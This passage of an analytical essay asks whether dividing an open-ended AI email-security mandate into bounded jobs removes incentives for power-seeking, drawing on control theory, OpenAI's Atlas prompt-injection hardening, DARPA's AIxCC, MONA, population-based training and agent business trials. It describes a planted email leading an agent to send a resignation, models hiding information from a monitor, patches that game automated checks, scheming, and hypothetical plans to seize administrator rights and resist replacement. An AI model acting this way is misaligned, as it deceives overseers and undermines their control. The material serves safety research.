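5. The total cannot fall below zero, so the costs of the individual steps must shrink towards zero. With costs like those in the example, the plant settles at its target.

The condition on the terminal cost accounts for the distant future. Summed over all later steps, it implies that the terminal cost is at least as large as the cost of following the fallback rule forever. The safe region also depends on the whole future, since it contains only states from which the fallback rule works indefinitely. The controller can plan over a short period because engineers have already accounted for what comes after it.

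Sometimes a longer plan is enough. In the temperature example, a controller that plans three steps ahead with no terminal cost halves the error each time, because the benefit of a correction now arrives before the plan ends.

For the email assistant, the equivalent of a terminal cost is a handover score, which rates the condition each job leaves the system in. In the earlier example, the assistant lost 20 units by obtaining administrator rights and gained later benefits worth 99 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the handover score credits a job with those 99 units, the assistant has a reason to seize the rights even in a one-day job. The company can leave the rights out of the score, or deduct points for them, and still give credit for repaired weaknesses. This is an advantage over a single long-term planner, because people can read and edit the score.

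They can't copy the engineers' guarantee, though. The proof needs a model of how the plant behaves and a fallback rule known to work indefinitely. Engineers can allow for disturbances of limited size, but an AI, unlike a chemical plant, could study its controller to find a disturbance that the model of its behavior left out.

### Restarting with longer and longer runs

A second exact result comes from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory in which a learner chooses an option in each round and then finds out how well every option did. For the company, a round might be a day and the options might be different filter settings. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single option that turned out best. Some algorithms guarantee a regret of at most *c*√*n* over *n* rounds, where *c* is a constant, but they require *n* in advance to set how quickly they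 adjust.

An endless mandate provides no *n*. The doubling trick gets round this by running the algorithm for one round, starting it afresh for two rounds, then for four, eight and so on. Suppose that *T* rounds have passed and the current run is due to last 2<sup>*M*</sup> rounds. Counting the guarantee for that run in full, the total regret is at most

*c*(1 + √2 + (√2)<sup>2</sup> + … + (√2)<sup>*M*</sup>) = *c*((√2)<sup>*M*+1</sup> − 1)/(√2 − 1)

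The earlier runs took 2<sup>*M*</sup> − 1 rounds between them, so *T* is at least 2<sup>*M*</sup>, and (√2)<sup>*M*</sup> is at most √*T*. The total regret is therefore less than

*c*√*T* × √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.41*c*√*T*

If *T* were known in advance, the guarantee would be *c*√*T*. Not knowing when the mandate will end makes the guarantee worse by a factor of at most 3.41, however long the mandate lasts.

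Every run has a fixed end date, which seems to support Drexler, but each run is twice as long as the one before. After 1,023 days the learner has finished ten runs, the last of which took 512 days, and its next run will take 1,024. If the company instead restarts the learner every 30 days, each run can add *c*√30 to the regret, so the total guarantee grows in proportion to *T* instead of √*T*. After 1,023 days, the guarantee is 32*c* for a learner that knew the length in advance, 75*c* with doubling and about 190*c* with monthly restarts. These are worst-case figures, but the gaps between them widen as *T* grows.

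A drawback of short runs here is that each one starts without what the last one learned. The company could pass notes from one run to the next, though this makes the runs less separate. The result also assumes that today's choice doesn't affect which losses are possible tomorrow, but in security work it often does.

### A repair that pays off after 90 days

Suppose the defender could move the company to a mail program that holds every message to an unfamiliar address until an employee approves it. Preparing the move would take time away from testing, so the company would lose 20 units of protection now. Staff would need 90 days to switch, and the new program would then add 1 unit of protection a day.

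If the company hires a system for 30 days and scores it on those 30 days, a system that starts the move loses 20 units and gains nothing. Every later system faces the same choice. After a year, each of the twelve systems has made the best choice for its own job, but the company still has the old mail program. If the first system had started the move on its first day, the company would have lost 20 units and gained 275 by the end of the year.

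The company could order longer jobs, since the repair becomes worthwhile in a job that lasts more than 110 days. However, the administrator rights in the earlier example also take 20 units to acquire, and they add 1 unit per step from the start. If a step is a day, they make up for those 20 units after 20 days. A 30-day job is therefore too short to encourage the useful repair but long enough to encourage the unwanted seizure of control. No job length encourages only the repair, because the seizure becomes worthwhile sooner.

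A handover score could fix the problem by giving more than 20 units of credit for starting the move and none for administrator rights. The right amount of credit depends on how long the company will keep using the assistant, so someone has to make a long-term forecast.

Alternatively, the company could order the move as a separate job, with 30 days to prepare the new program and a list of tests that it must pass. This fits Drexler's model well because the job has a clear end and the system doing it doesn't need to plan for next year. The company already looked beyond the 90 days when it decided to order the move. Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand such strategic decisions to AI systems, while Carlsmith expects competition to push them into doing so. How safe it is to divide the mandate this way depends partly on which of them is right.

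### How OpenAI kept hardening Atlas

OpenAI has carried out a real mandate of this kind as a series of jobs. In October 2025 it released Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode in which ChatGPT could read pages, click and type for the user. The agent could therefore meet hidden instructions in the user's email, just like the company's assistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how a round of security work proceeds:

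1. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. The attacker can try out a draft attack in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning.
2. A round begins when this attacker finds a new class of attacks that work. In one example, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf.
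3. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent against the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed.
4. Its staff also use the records of the attacks to improve other defences, such as monitoring and the safety instructions that the model receives.
5. OpenAI ships the result. In December 2025, all Atlas users received a newly trained agent with stronger safeguards around it.
6. The next round begins when the attacker finds another class of attacks, or when OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique and feeds it into the same process.

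This fits Drexler's description closely. Each round produces something definite, and the browser agent doesn't need any goal about its own security next year. OpenAI keeps the standing mandate and pays for the next search. The attacker does learn to pursue distant goals, but only within a simulated task that ends. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train it because realistic attacks can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and success or failure is known only late in the attempt.

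OpenAI doesn't expect a last round. It compares prompt injection to scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to keep reducing the risk and to make attacks harder. That aim has no threshold, so OpenAI has to use its budget and judgement to decide when a round has done enough.

Changes in both the product and the attacks kept giving OpenAI reasons for more work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes record that in February 2026 the agent became more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails, so it also reads more text written by strangers. None of the eighteen entries up to 10 March mentions an update against prompt injection, so outsiders can't use the notes to count the rounds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported in March that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled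 social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. In June, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into bypassing their guardrails, as Mascellino reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026).

By July, OpenAI had built the search for attacks into the training of its main models. Its new attacker, GPT-Red, discards attacks that fail and develops those that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). GPT-Red learns by playing against a collection of defending models. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. The company credits GPT-Red with much of GPT-5.6 Sol's improved resistance to attacks. The attacker and defenders adapt to each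 other within one training run, and people decide when the run starts and how much computing power it may use.

OpenAI then withdrew Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days to move before the browser was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its release. OpenAI explained that browsers need "ongoing security maintenance" and that it didn't want people to stay on one that might stop receiving updates. The agent features moved to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where they still need protection.

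A mandate without an end date can thus end long before anyone has fulfilled it, because the product it covers disappears. A repair specific to Atlas that took 300 days to produce a benefit would have been wasted even if OpenAI had made it on the day of the release, whereas better training methods can carry over to the next product. Whoever sets the credit for a 90-day repair has to guess both how attackers will behave and how long the product will last.

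### A timed contest to find and fix flaws

Security work was much more bounded in the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on real open-source software. Each team could use $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

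The scoring rewarded speed and gave teams nothing for preparing for the period after the final. A correct patch earned up to 6 points and an input that proved a flaw earned up to 2, but these values fell over time, to half for a last-minute submission. Inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, which is 68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of those found. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

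That price is per "task", and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task was any scored success, such as proving a flaw or correctly judging a bug report. It also shows that the teams spent about $359,000 altogether. Dividing that total by the 43 patched flaws gives roughly $8,300 per flaw, although this includes the cost of seven teams duplicating one another's work. The teams could have spent $945,000, so most of them were stopped by the time limit or a breakdown before they ran out of money.

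Zhang and colleagues report that the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through, and that the winner built up most of its lead after that. A single standard technique could find about half of the planted flaws. Ordering separate jobs, each with a fresh start, has a practical advantage here unrelated to power-seeking, because a crash then ends only one job instead of stopping work for the rest of the week.

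The final also shows how a finite job can appear finished when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues asked two simpler AI agents to repair the planted flaws, then had people review the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 38 per cent of these patches from one agent and 46 per cent from the other. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause. For example, where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, an agent might cap the number of repetitions. If a job ends when the crash stops, such a patch scores the same as a real repair, and the difference shows up only later.

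The organisers had planted the flaws themselves, so they knew the remaining work was the nine that the systems had missed. They had no list of the real flaws already in the software, so nobody knows how many of those are left. DARPA counted 18 real flaws that the systems discovered, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

Even so, security work on ordinary software is easier to divide into finite jobs than security work on a language model. In two-thirds of the scored projects, the systems had to examine a particular change to the code, which defined what to inspect. A correct repair also lasts until someone changes the code again, although researchers still find old flaws in unchanged code. But OpenAI may need a new round for an unchanged browser agent whenever an attacker thinks of a more persuasive email.

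After the final, DARPA paid the teams to look for flaws in important open-source software. It again set limits, with at most $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The teams had found 83 flaws when the paid work ended in March 2026. The search stopped when the payments ended, but that was no evidence that the software's maintainers could stop looking for flaws.

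## How a series of short jobs can come to serve a long-term aim

If a company orders one short security job after another, none of the systems doing the work needs a goal that extends to next year. But someone must decide how the jobs fit together, and the company may want to automate that too. In the online discussion of Drexler's report, the sympathetic reader suggested pairing a planner, which thinks for an hour and writes a plan for a long-term task, with an executor, which takes the plan and carries out its next step. Each job is bounded, so each could be a service. The reader argued that the pair would be generally intelligent without having any convergent instrumental subgoals.

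The critic asked why a plan should be harmless just because the job of writing it was short. Someone might ask for a plan to cure cancer and get one that causes human extinction and deceives anybody who might prevent it. The reader agreed and withdrew the claim. The dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan it wrote. The reader still felt this made them easier to deal with, but couldn't really say why.

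### What an hour of planning can produce

Suppose the company asks for the plan that gives its email assistant the best chance of staying secure for ten years. The plan might include obtaining administrator rights in March and persuading managers in June not to replace the defender, because both steps improve the assistant's chances over the ten years. The planner gains nothing from these steps because it stops running after an hour, and neither does the executor, because its job is to carry out one step.

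Drexler's argument from bounded duration therefore explains only why a system with a short job has no use for power of its own. A time limit on the system doesn't restrict what its output does after the job ends, so a company that orders long-term plans has to limit the plans' aims separately.

The services model still has the advantage that people can read the plan before anything happens, strike out the administrator rights and order another version. The reader contrasted this with a single agent trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, which would have no separate plan to read and would resist changes to its goal. The critic pointed out that somebody in a hurry could skip the inspection and train the planner to write plans for machines instead of people. The reader hoped that readable plans would become standard because developers would gain little by leaving them out. Neither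 had evidence about how large that gain would be.

Inspection also requires people who can judge what they read. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that people can often judge plans that they couldn't have written. Someone who doesn't know how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year could ask an AI system for the next step and reward each suggestion as soon as it arrives. If the person can recognise good steps, the system's best way to earn the reward is to suggest steps that lead to the money. If the person is a poor judge, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed for a takeover. This is somewhat reassuring about takeovers but less so about email, where a company could lose its invoices because of a security plan that looks good but doesn't work.

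### How powerful each service should be

Another commentator summed up the objections to Drexler's model as a trade-off in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

The company has to choose between services that each check one message and a service that plans the whole defence. The single-message services are easy to test, but even a hundred of them don't form a defence until something coordinates them. The planning service does the coordinating, but its plans are much harder to check. The commentator worried that an overseer trained to combine the small services might use them for a goal of its own. Defenders of the model would answer that the overseer can itself consist of bounded services, so the dispute is about how well such an arrangement competes.

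Whether a series of short jobs comes to serve a long-term aim also depends on how much people can check without slowing the work down. The sympathetic reader expected people to keep control of important decisions and otherwise follow AI advice much as drivers follow Google Maps, checking only that it isn't sending them down a closed road. The commentator thought this amounted to letting the AI act freely while a person stood ready to stop it, and compared that person to a company's board of directors. The Google Maps comparison seems too optimistic for a powerful planner. A driver can see that a road is closed, but a manager reading the fourteenth step of a ten-year security plan may not see where it leads.

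The company knows where to find a written plan, but a long-term aim can also develop over a series of jobs without anyone writing it down, as long as something carries it from one job to the next.

### Notes for the next job

The company may let each system leave notes for its successor so that nothing useful is lost. Suppose the system that runs in March writes that an administrator keeps loosening the filter and that the next system should try to restrict this person's access. The April system can act on the notes without valuing anything beyond April. After a few rounds, the notes may describe a campaign that nobody ordered. An attacker could also start one by hiding an instruction in the notes.

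Drexler favours using fixed copies of a system that remember nothing of earlier problems. This prevents a series of short jobs from coming to serve a long-term aim, but the system then has to rediscover in each job what it found in the last. Alternatively, people can read the notes from each job before passing them to the next, which is practical as long as the notes are short and clear.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a design that keeps the memory and removes the reason to misuse it. The system works in episodes, which are self-contained runs of a task with their own rewards. It learns from the history of all its episodes but chooses each action only for the reward in the current one. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.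 Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any steps that remain earn 0. The argument for safety is short:

1. The system chooses actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the world outside until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed.
4. Power in the outside world therefore can't increase the reward that the system is pursuing.

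This works if the system understands where its rewards come from, but it has to learn that from experience. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Past experience fits both theories if nobody has ever altered the memory. Under the second, the system could have reason to trick the operator into starting something that later changes the stored number.

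Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the system prefer theories that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. A theory can need less memory if it treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and a system using such a theory has no reason to influence the outside world. They prove that as this preference becomes stronger, the probability that the system will use only harmless theories from some episode onwards approaches 1.

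The proof does not establish how many episodes that takes. It assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful theory needs more memory than the true one, which is plausible but unproven. It also assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers. To ensure that, the system would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so no real computer could run it.

The design still shows that memory alone doesn't produce a long-term aim, because the system can remember a thousand episodes and have no reason to prepare for the next. The company could use part of the design for research by having a system attack a copy of the assistant on an isolated computer. But the company couldn't isolate the defender that handles live mail, because every message the defender blocks or passes affects the outside world before the job is over.

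### Credit for what happens later

A short job also acquires a long horizon if its score depends on what happens after it ends. Suppose twelve systems take turns defending the mailbox for a month each. At the end of the year, the company rates all of them on the year's total breaches and uses the ratings for training. The training then favours systems that also work to prevent breaches in later months, although each ran for only one month.

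Ordinary reinforcement learning does the same thing within an episode, because it judges each action by its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replaced those later rewards with a forecast. Their method judges the action at step *i* by

*r*<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup> + *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>

where *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The company's handover score works in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training under this rule gives a system no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

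Researchers tested MONA in three settings and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards. In one setting, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. It was rewarded both for correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its programs passed these tests but failed better, independent ones. Under MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did much better on the independent tests.

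In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model whose summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. For a Welsh applicant, it described income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the label made no difference to its decisions.

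The last setting was a simple grid world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected the box going in. The agent could block the camera with a box, get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. An agent that optimised only one step ahead didn't do this, but blocking the camera became more likely as the horizon grew. When the overseer's forecasts were inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, there were some horizons at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

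The approval has to be based on a forecast, because basing it on real results reopens the route. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the outcome as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone. The company would make the same mistake if it based January's handover score on the number of breaches in February. To block the route, it has to score each job on what people expect to come of it and not change the score afterwards, even though later breaches are the best evidence of whether the work was good.

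Training the defender with MONA could make the defence worse. Farquhar and colleagues point to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Similarly, the company's defender would learn only the long-term repairs whose value people can foresee. MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and they developed it for much more capable ones.

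### Keeping the version that lasted best

Even if the company scores every job separately and wipes the defender's memory, it still has to choose which version of the defender to use next. Suppose it runs twenty versions, each in a different department, and replaces the worst four every month with copies of the best four, judging them only on the last day of the month. One version happens to pester staff until they stop changing the filter's settings. This takes time away from filtering at first but prevents breaches later, so by the last day that version is among the best and the company copies it. The company's selection therefore favours influence over staff, even though the company never rewarded it directly.

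*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this effect in a game where a learner chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. The discount factor is zero, so the learner should ignore the next step and defect, as learners trained in a standard way did.

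Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They compared the learners only on their reward in the last step before each replacement. Many populations now learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacements. One step is enough to favour cooperation because a learner that cooperates often has usually just cooperated, so it starts the step in a better position and tends to earn more. A learner that cooperates with probability *p* at every step earns (*p* − 1)/2 per step on average, which is −0.05 if it cooperates 90 per cent of the time and −0.45 if it cooperates 10 per cent of the time.

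The effect can appear even without a population. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. With a discount factor of zero, it still ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting. This made its reward estimates for the two actions nearly equal. Developers can't assume a system is short-sighted just because they set its discount factor to zero.

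In a simulated news service, population-based training produced recommenders that predicted users' clicks better, but also shifted users' interests further and changed the mix of people using the service faster. This happened only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity to change users.

Krueger and colleagues tried to block the effect by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that cooperates passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the simple tests, rotation brought cooperation down to nearly the original level, although small populations with very frequent replacements still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Rotation didn't work well in the news simulation. The company could rotate its versions between departments, or compare them all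 on identical fresh copies of the mail system, where none would benefit from changes it had made earlier. But a fresh copy would contain no real staff to influence, so the test would be less realistic.

Carlsmith uses these results to distinguish two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is whatever developers choose to treat as one run, such as a game or a conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises a system for ignoring consequences. If training lasts from January to July, that period can't exceed six months, but it may be much longer than the run developers had in mind. A system given month-long jobs can therefore be trained to consider consequences over a year, if training lasts that long. Carlsmith expects selection between versions to be a weaker influence than training itself, and considers some broad forms of it, such as researchers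 keeping the methods that work best, too weak to matter much. That may be right for a single training run, but under a standing mandate such selection could continue for many years.

### Tendencies without a will

Drexler responds to such worries by arguing that a collection of services can have tropisms, such as a tendency to survive and grow, without having a will. He also considers it circular to argue that the collection would act to turn itself into an agent, because acting that way would already require a will.

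The experiments by Krueger and colleagues fit his description. No learner in the game planned ahead or valued the future, but the population came to behave as if it did. Because no learner has a plan, developers can stop the tendency by changing the conditions that produce it. If rotation removes the advantage of cooperating, no learner looks for a way around the rotation, as an agent with a long-term goal might.

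But a company can lose control of its mail system to a tropism as well as to a will. If it keeps copying whichever defender is hardest to interfere with, after enough rounds the staff may find that they can't change the settings, although no system intended this. Drexler warns that coupled services could develop unintended and possibly dangerous agent-like behaviour, and says there is no bright line between agents and other systems. He therefore recommends studying collections of services both as engineered systems that should be stable and transparent, and as possible agents. His point about wills is a good reply to people who infer a scheming mind from a pattern of growth, but it gives no reason to expect the pattern to be harmless.

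### Goals that outgrow their training

A model can also start every job with a long-term aim. The power-seeking theorems take an agent's reward and discount factor as given, but a model's goals come from training and may extend further into the future than the training tasks did. If they do, nothing has to pass from one job to the next, because every copy of the model starts with the same goals.

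Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. Humans are a partial precedent, since some people care about what happens in a trillion years, although evolution has run for only a few billion.

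One reason to expect models to have goals with no time limit is that they would have to learn a limit as an extra feature. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still have the goal of solving it when the time is up. Models may also measure time in words or steps, in which case a limit learned in training might not match any fixed length of time when the model is in use.

However, training never directly rewards concern for what happens after an episode, and it penalises such concern whenever it lowers the model's score. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The model would earn a low score, and training would make such letters less likely.

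Longer training tasks probably raise the risk. Carlsmith suspects, partly on intuition, that month-long tasks build habits of long-term reasoning that a long-term goal could use, though they don't push a model to care about the distant future any more than five-minute tasks do. For goals that take a year or more, developers can't wait for the results of enough trials. They may instead use short tasks and reward whatever they think will help in the long run, hoping that the model comes to care about the same results. If this succeeds, they have deliberately created a goal that reaches beyond the episode. Their judgements will also be imprecise. They may see that a decision will help the company over three years but miss the harm it will do to others, so the model could learn a somewhat different long-term goal from the one they wanted.

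This is awkward for MONA, which also combines short training steps with judgements about the long term. It removes the reward for influencing later steps, but a model may still come to aim for the later results that its overseer cares about. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method only removes an incentive and can't guarantee what a model will do. So even if the company keeps a long-term aim out of the scores, the model might still develop one.

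Carlsmith suggests testing for such goals during training. Developers could offer the coin collector a chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and train it not to accept. They could give the email defender tasks in which it can neglect today's mail to obtain rights that become useful only after the task ends. This works best before a model understands that it is in training, because a model that does understand might turn down the offer so that developers don't change its goal. Carlsmith calls a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later a schemer. Carlsmith put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat above human level, pursues coherent goals, understands its situation and has trained on long and varied real-world tasks.

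That estimate concerns models trained on long tasks, and companies don't need such models for everything. Carlsmith thinks models with short-term goals can do a lot of valuable safety work, including finding bugs and running short security tests. Most of the jobs the company divided its mandate into are of this sort.

### What training favours

Newer work examines how traits spread during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level from one round to the next:

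change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

For example, suppose that in 20 per cent of its attempts at a job, the defender also prepares for the time after the job. These attempts are more thorough, so they score 0.6 on average, while the others score 0.5. If each type of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its score, the share that includes preparation rises to 23 per cent after one round and about 61 per cent after ten. The preparation earns no reward itself, but it spreads because it accompanies thoroughness, which raises the score. In the paper's simulations, too, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was correlated with good performance and less common when the correlation was negative.

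A concern for reward itself may spread in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Such a model may not care about anything beyond its current job, but it will adopt whatever time horizon its scoring has, so a careless rule for giving credit would matter more.

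*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should favour reward-seeking. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

This complicates the advice to train against long-term goals with many different tasks. Such training can expose a model that sacrifices performance on its current task for a later goal, but it may also favour a model that works out what each grader rewards. That may still be an improvement, because Carlsmith considers models that seek reward only within an episode less dangerous than schemers, partly because their goals don't extend long past the episode. They also tend to reveal themselves if developers offer a reward for misbehaving.

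Some models also take their own training into account. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes act with later versions in mind, and that some describe these as future versions of themselves. Occasional reasoning of this kind falls well short of a sustained plan. But it gives a model a way to influence later jobs without keeping notes or running for a long time, because its behaviour in one job helps shape, through training, the model that does the next.

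The company can prevent this by never training a new defender on the old one's records, but it would then lose what those records show about how real attackers behave. Drexler expects developers to make full use of such experience. His example is self-driving cars, whose makers pool data from the whole fleet and train each new version centrally. He sees the chance to test each new version before release as an advantage. For a defender that reasons about its successors, such a test is reliable only if the defender behaves the same way in the test as it would at work.

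## What AI agents have done in long runs and in short tests

The arguments so far concern what a system would gain from looking beyond its current job. Records of AI agents at work show what systems have done and whether they behave worse when they work for longer. Many studies of these agents use the word "horizon", but seldom to mean how far ahead a system takes consequences into account.

### What METR's time horizon measures

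The best-known figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

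A model's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, not how long it can keep working. Models usually finish METR's tasks several times faster than people, so a model with an eight-hour time horizon may never have worked for eight hours. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the metric's main authors lists confusing the two as a common misreading and calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks were self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people, so it was unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. It has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable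 Tasks* (2026).

The time-horizon scale can't measure a standing mandate, because every task behind the estimates has a success criterion that a program can check at the end, and "keep the assistant secure" never ends. METR's rule for what counts as one task is more useful here. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. By that rule, ten years of checking emails one at a time is a very short task done very often. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Defending against attackers who adapt is closer to debugging such a system than to checking separate emails.

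### What researchers call "long-horizon"

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks and found that researchers routinely confuse long-horizon tasks, long context and long-term memory. A task is long-horizon if it takes many steps. A model has a long context if it can take in a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available later. Each can occur without the others. For example, a message filter that remembers every sender for years has long-term memory, but each of its tasks takes only a few steps.

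The survey also calls METR's measure "autonomy time", which is confusing because it suggests the interpretation that METR rejects.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing how long a mandate lasts. It uses "work persistence" for the difference between responsibility that ends when an agent delivers its result and responsibility that continues through later events. The email defender has the second kind. But the arguments about self-preservation depend on a system's optimisation horizon, which none of these terms describes.

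### Agents that ran a business

Businesses are a natural test of long runs because they have to keep going. In 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each step is easy, but every model they tested failed in some runs. Typically, the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then got sidetracked. It rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't explain them.

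These models lost track of the task. An agent that forgets what stock it has is failing to look after its resources, which is nearly the opposite of hoarding them. Even this long test has an end date, at least in its later version, Vending-Bench 2, which scores a model on its bank balance after one simulated year.

Anthropic, Claude's developer, tried the same idea with real customers in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude sold goods at a loss, invented payment details and briefly claimed to be a person who could make deliveries. These failures also look like loss of the task. Claude also gave discounts to anyone who argued for one, which is better described as a shift of goal, from making a profit to pleasing whoever was asking. In a later phase, newer models with better tools and procedures ran the shop more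 successfully, although people could still talk them into unwise deals.

Rauno Arike and colleagues studied such shifts in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents one goal at the start of a simulated trading task and then exposed them to pressure towards another. All the models drifted to some extent, though the best kept to its original goal almost perfectly through a long run. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from the accumulated text, which is a different problem from an agent planning to secure its future.

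All of these studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models' failures can be more deliberate. Anthropic reports that in a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical but later convinced itself to do it. It was pursuing money, but probably for the business it had been told to run.

None of these agents is known to have fought to stay in charge of its shop. This is only weak evidence that agents with endless mandates wouldn't do so, because few researchers have looked. Chen and colleagues could assign only ten of the 1,419 papers in their original search to the category covering the theory of long-run failure and the oversight of long-running agents.

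### Tests that ended, and agents that went too far

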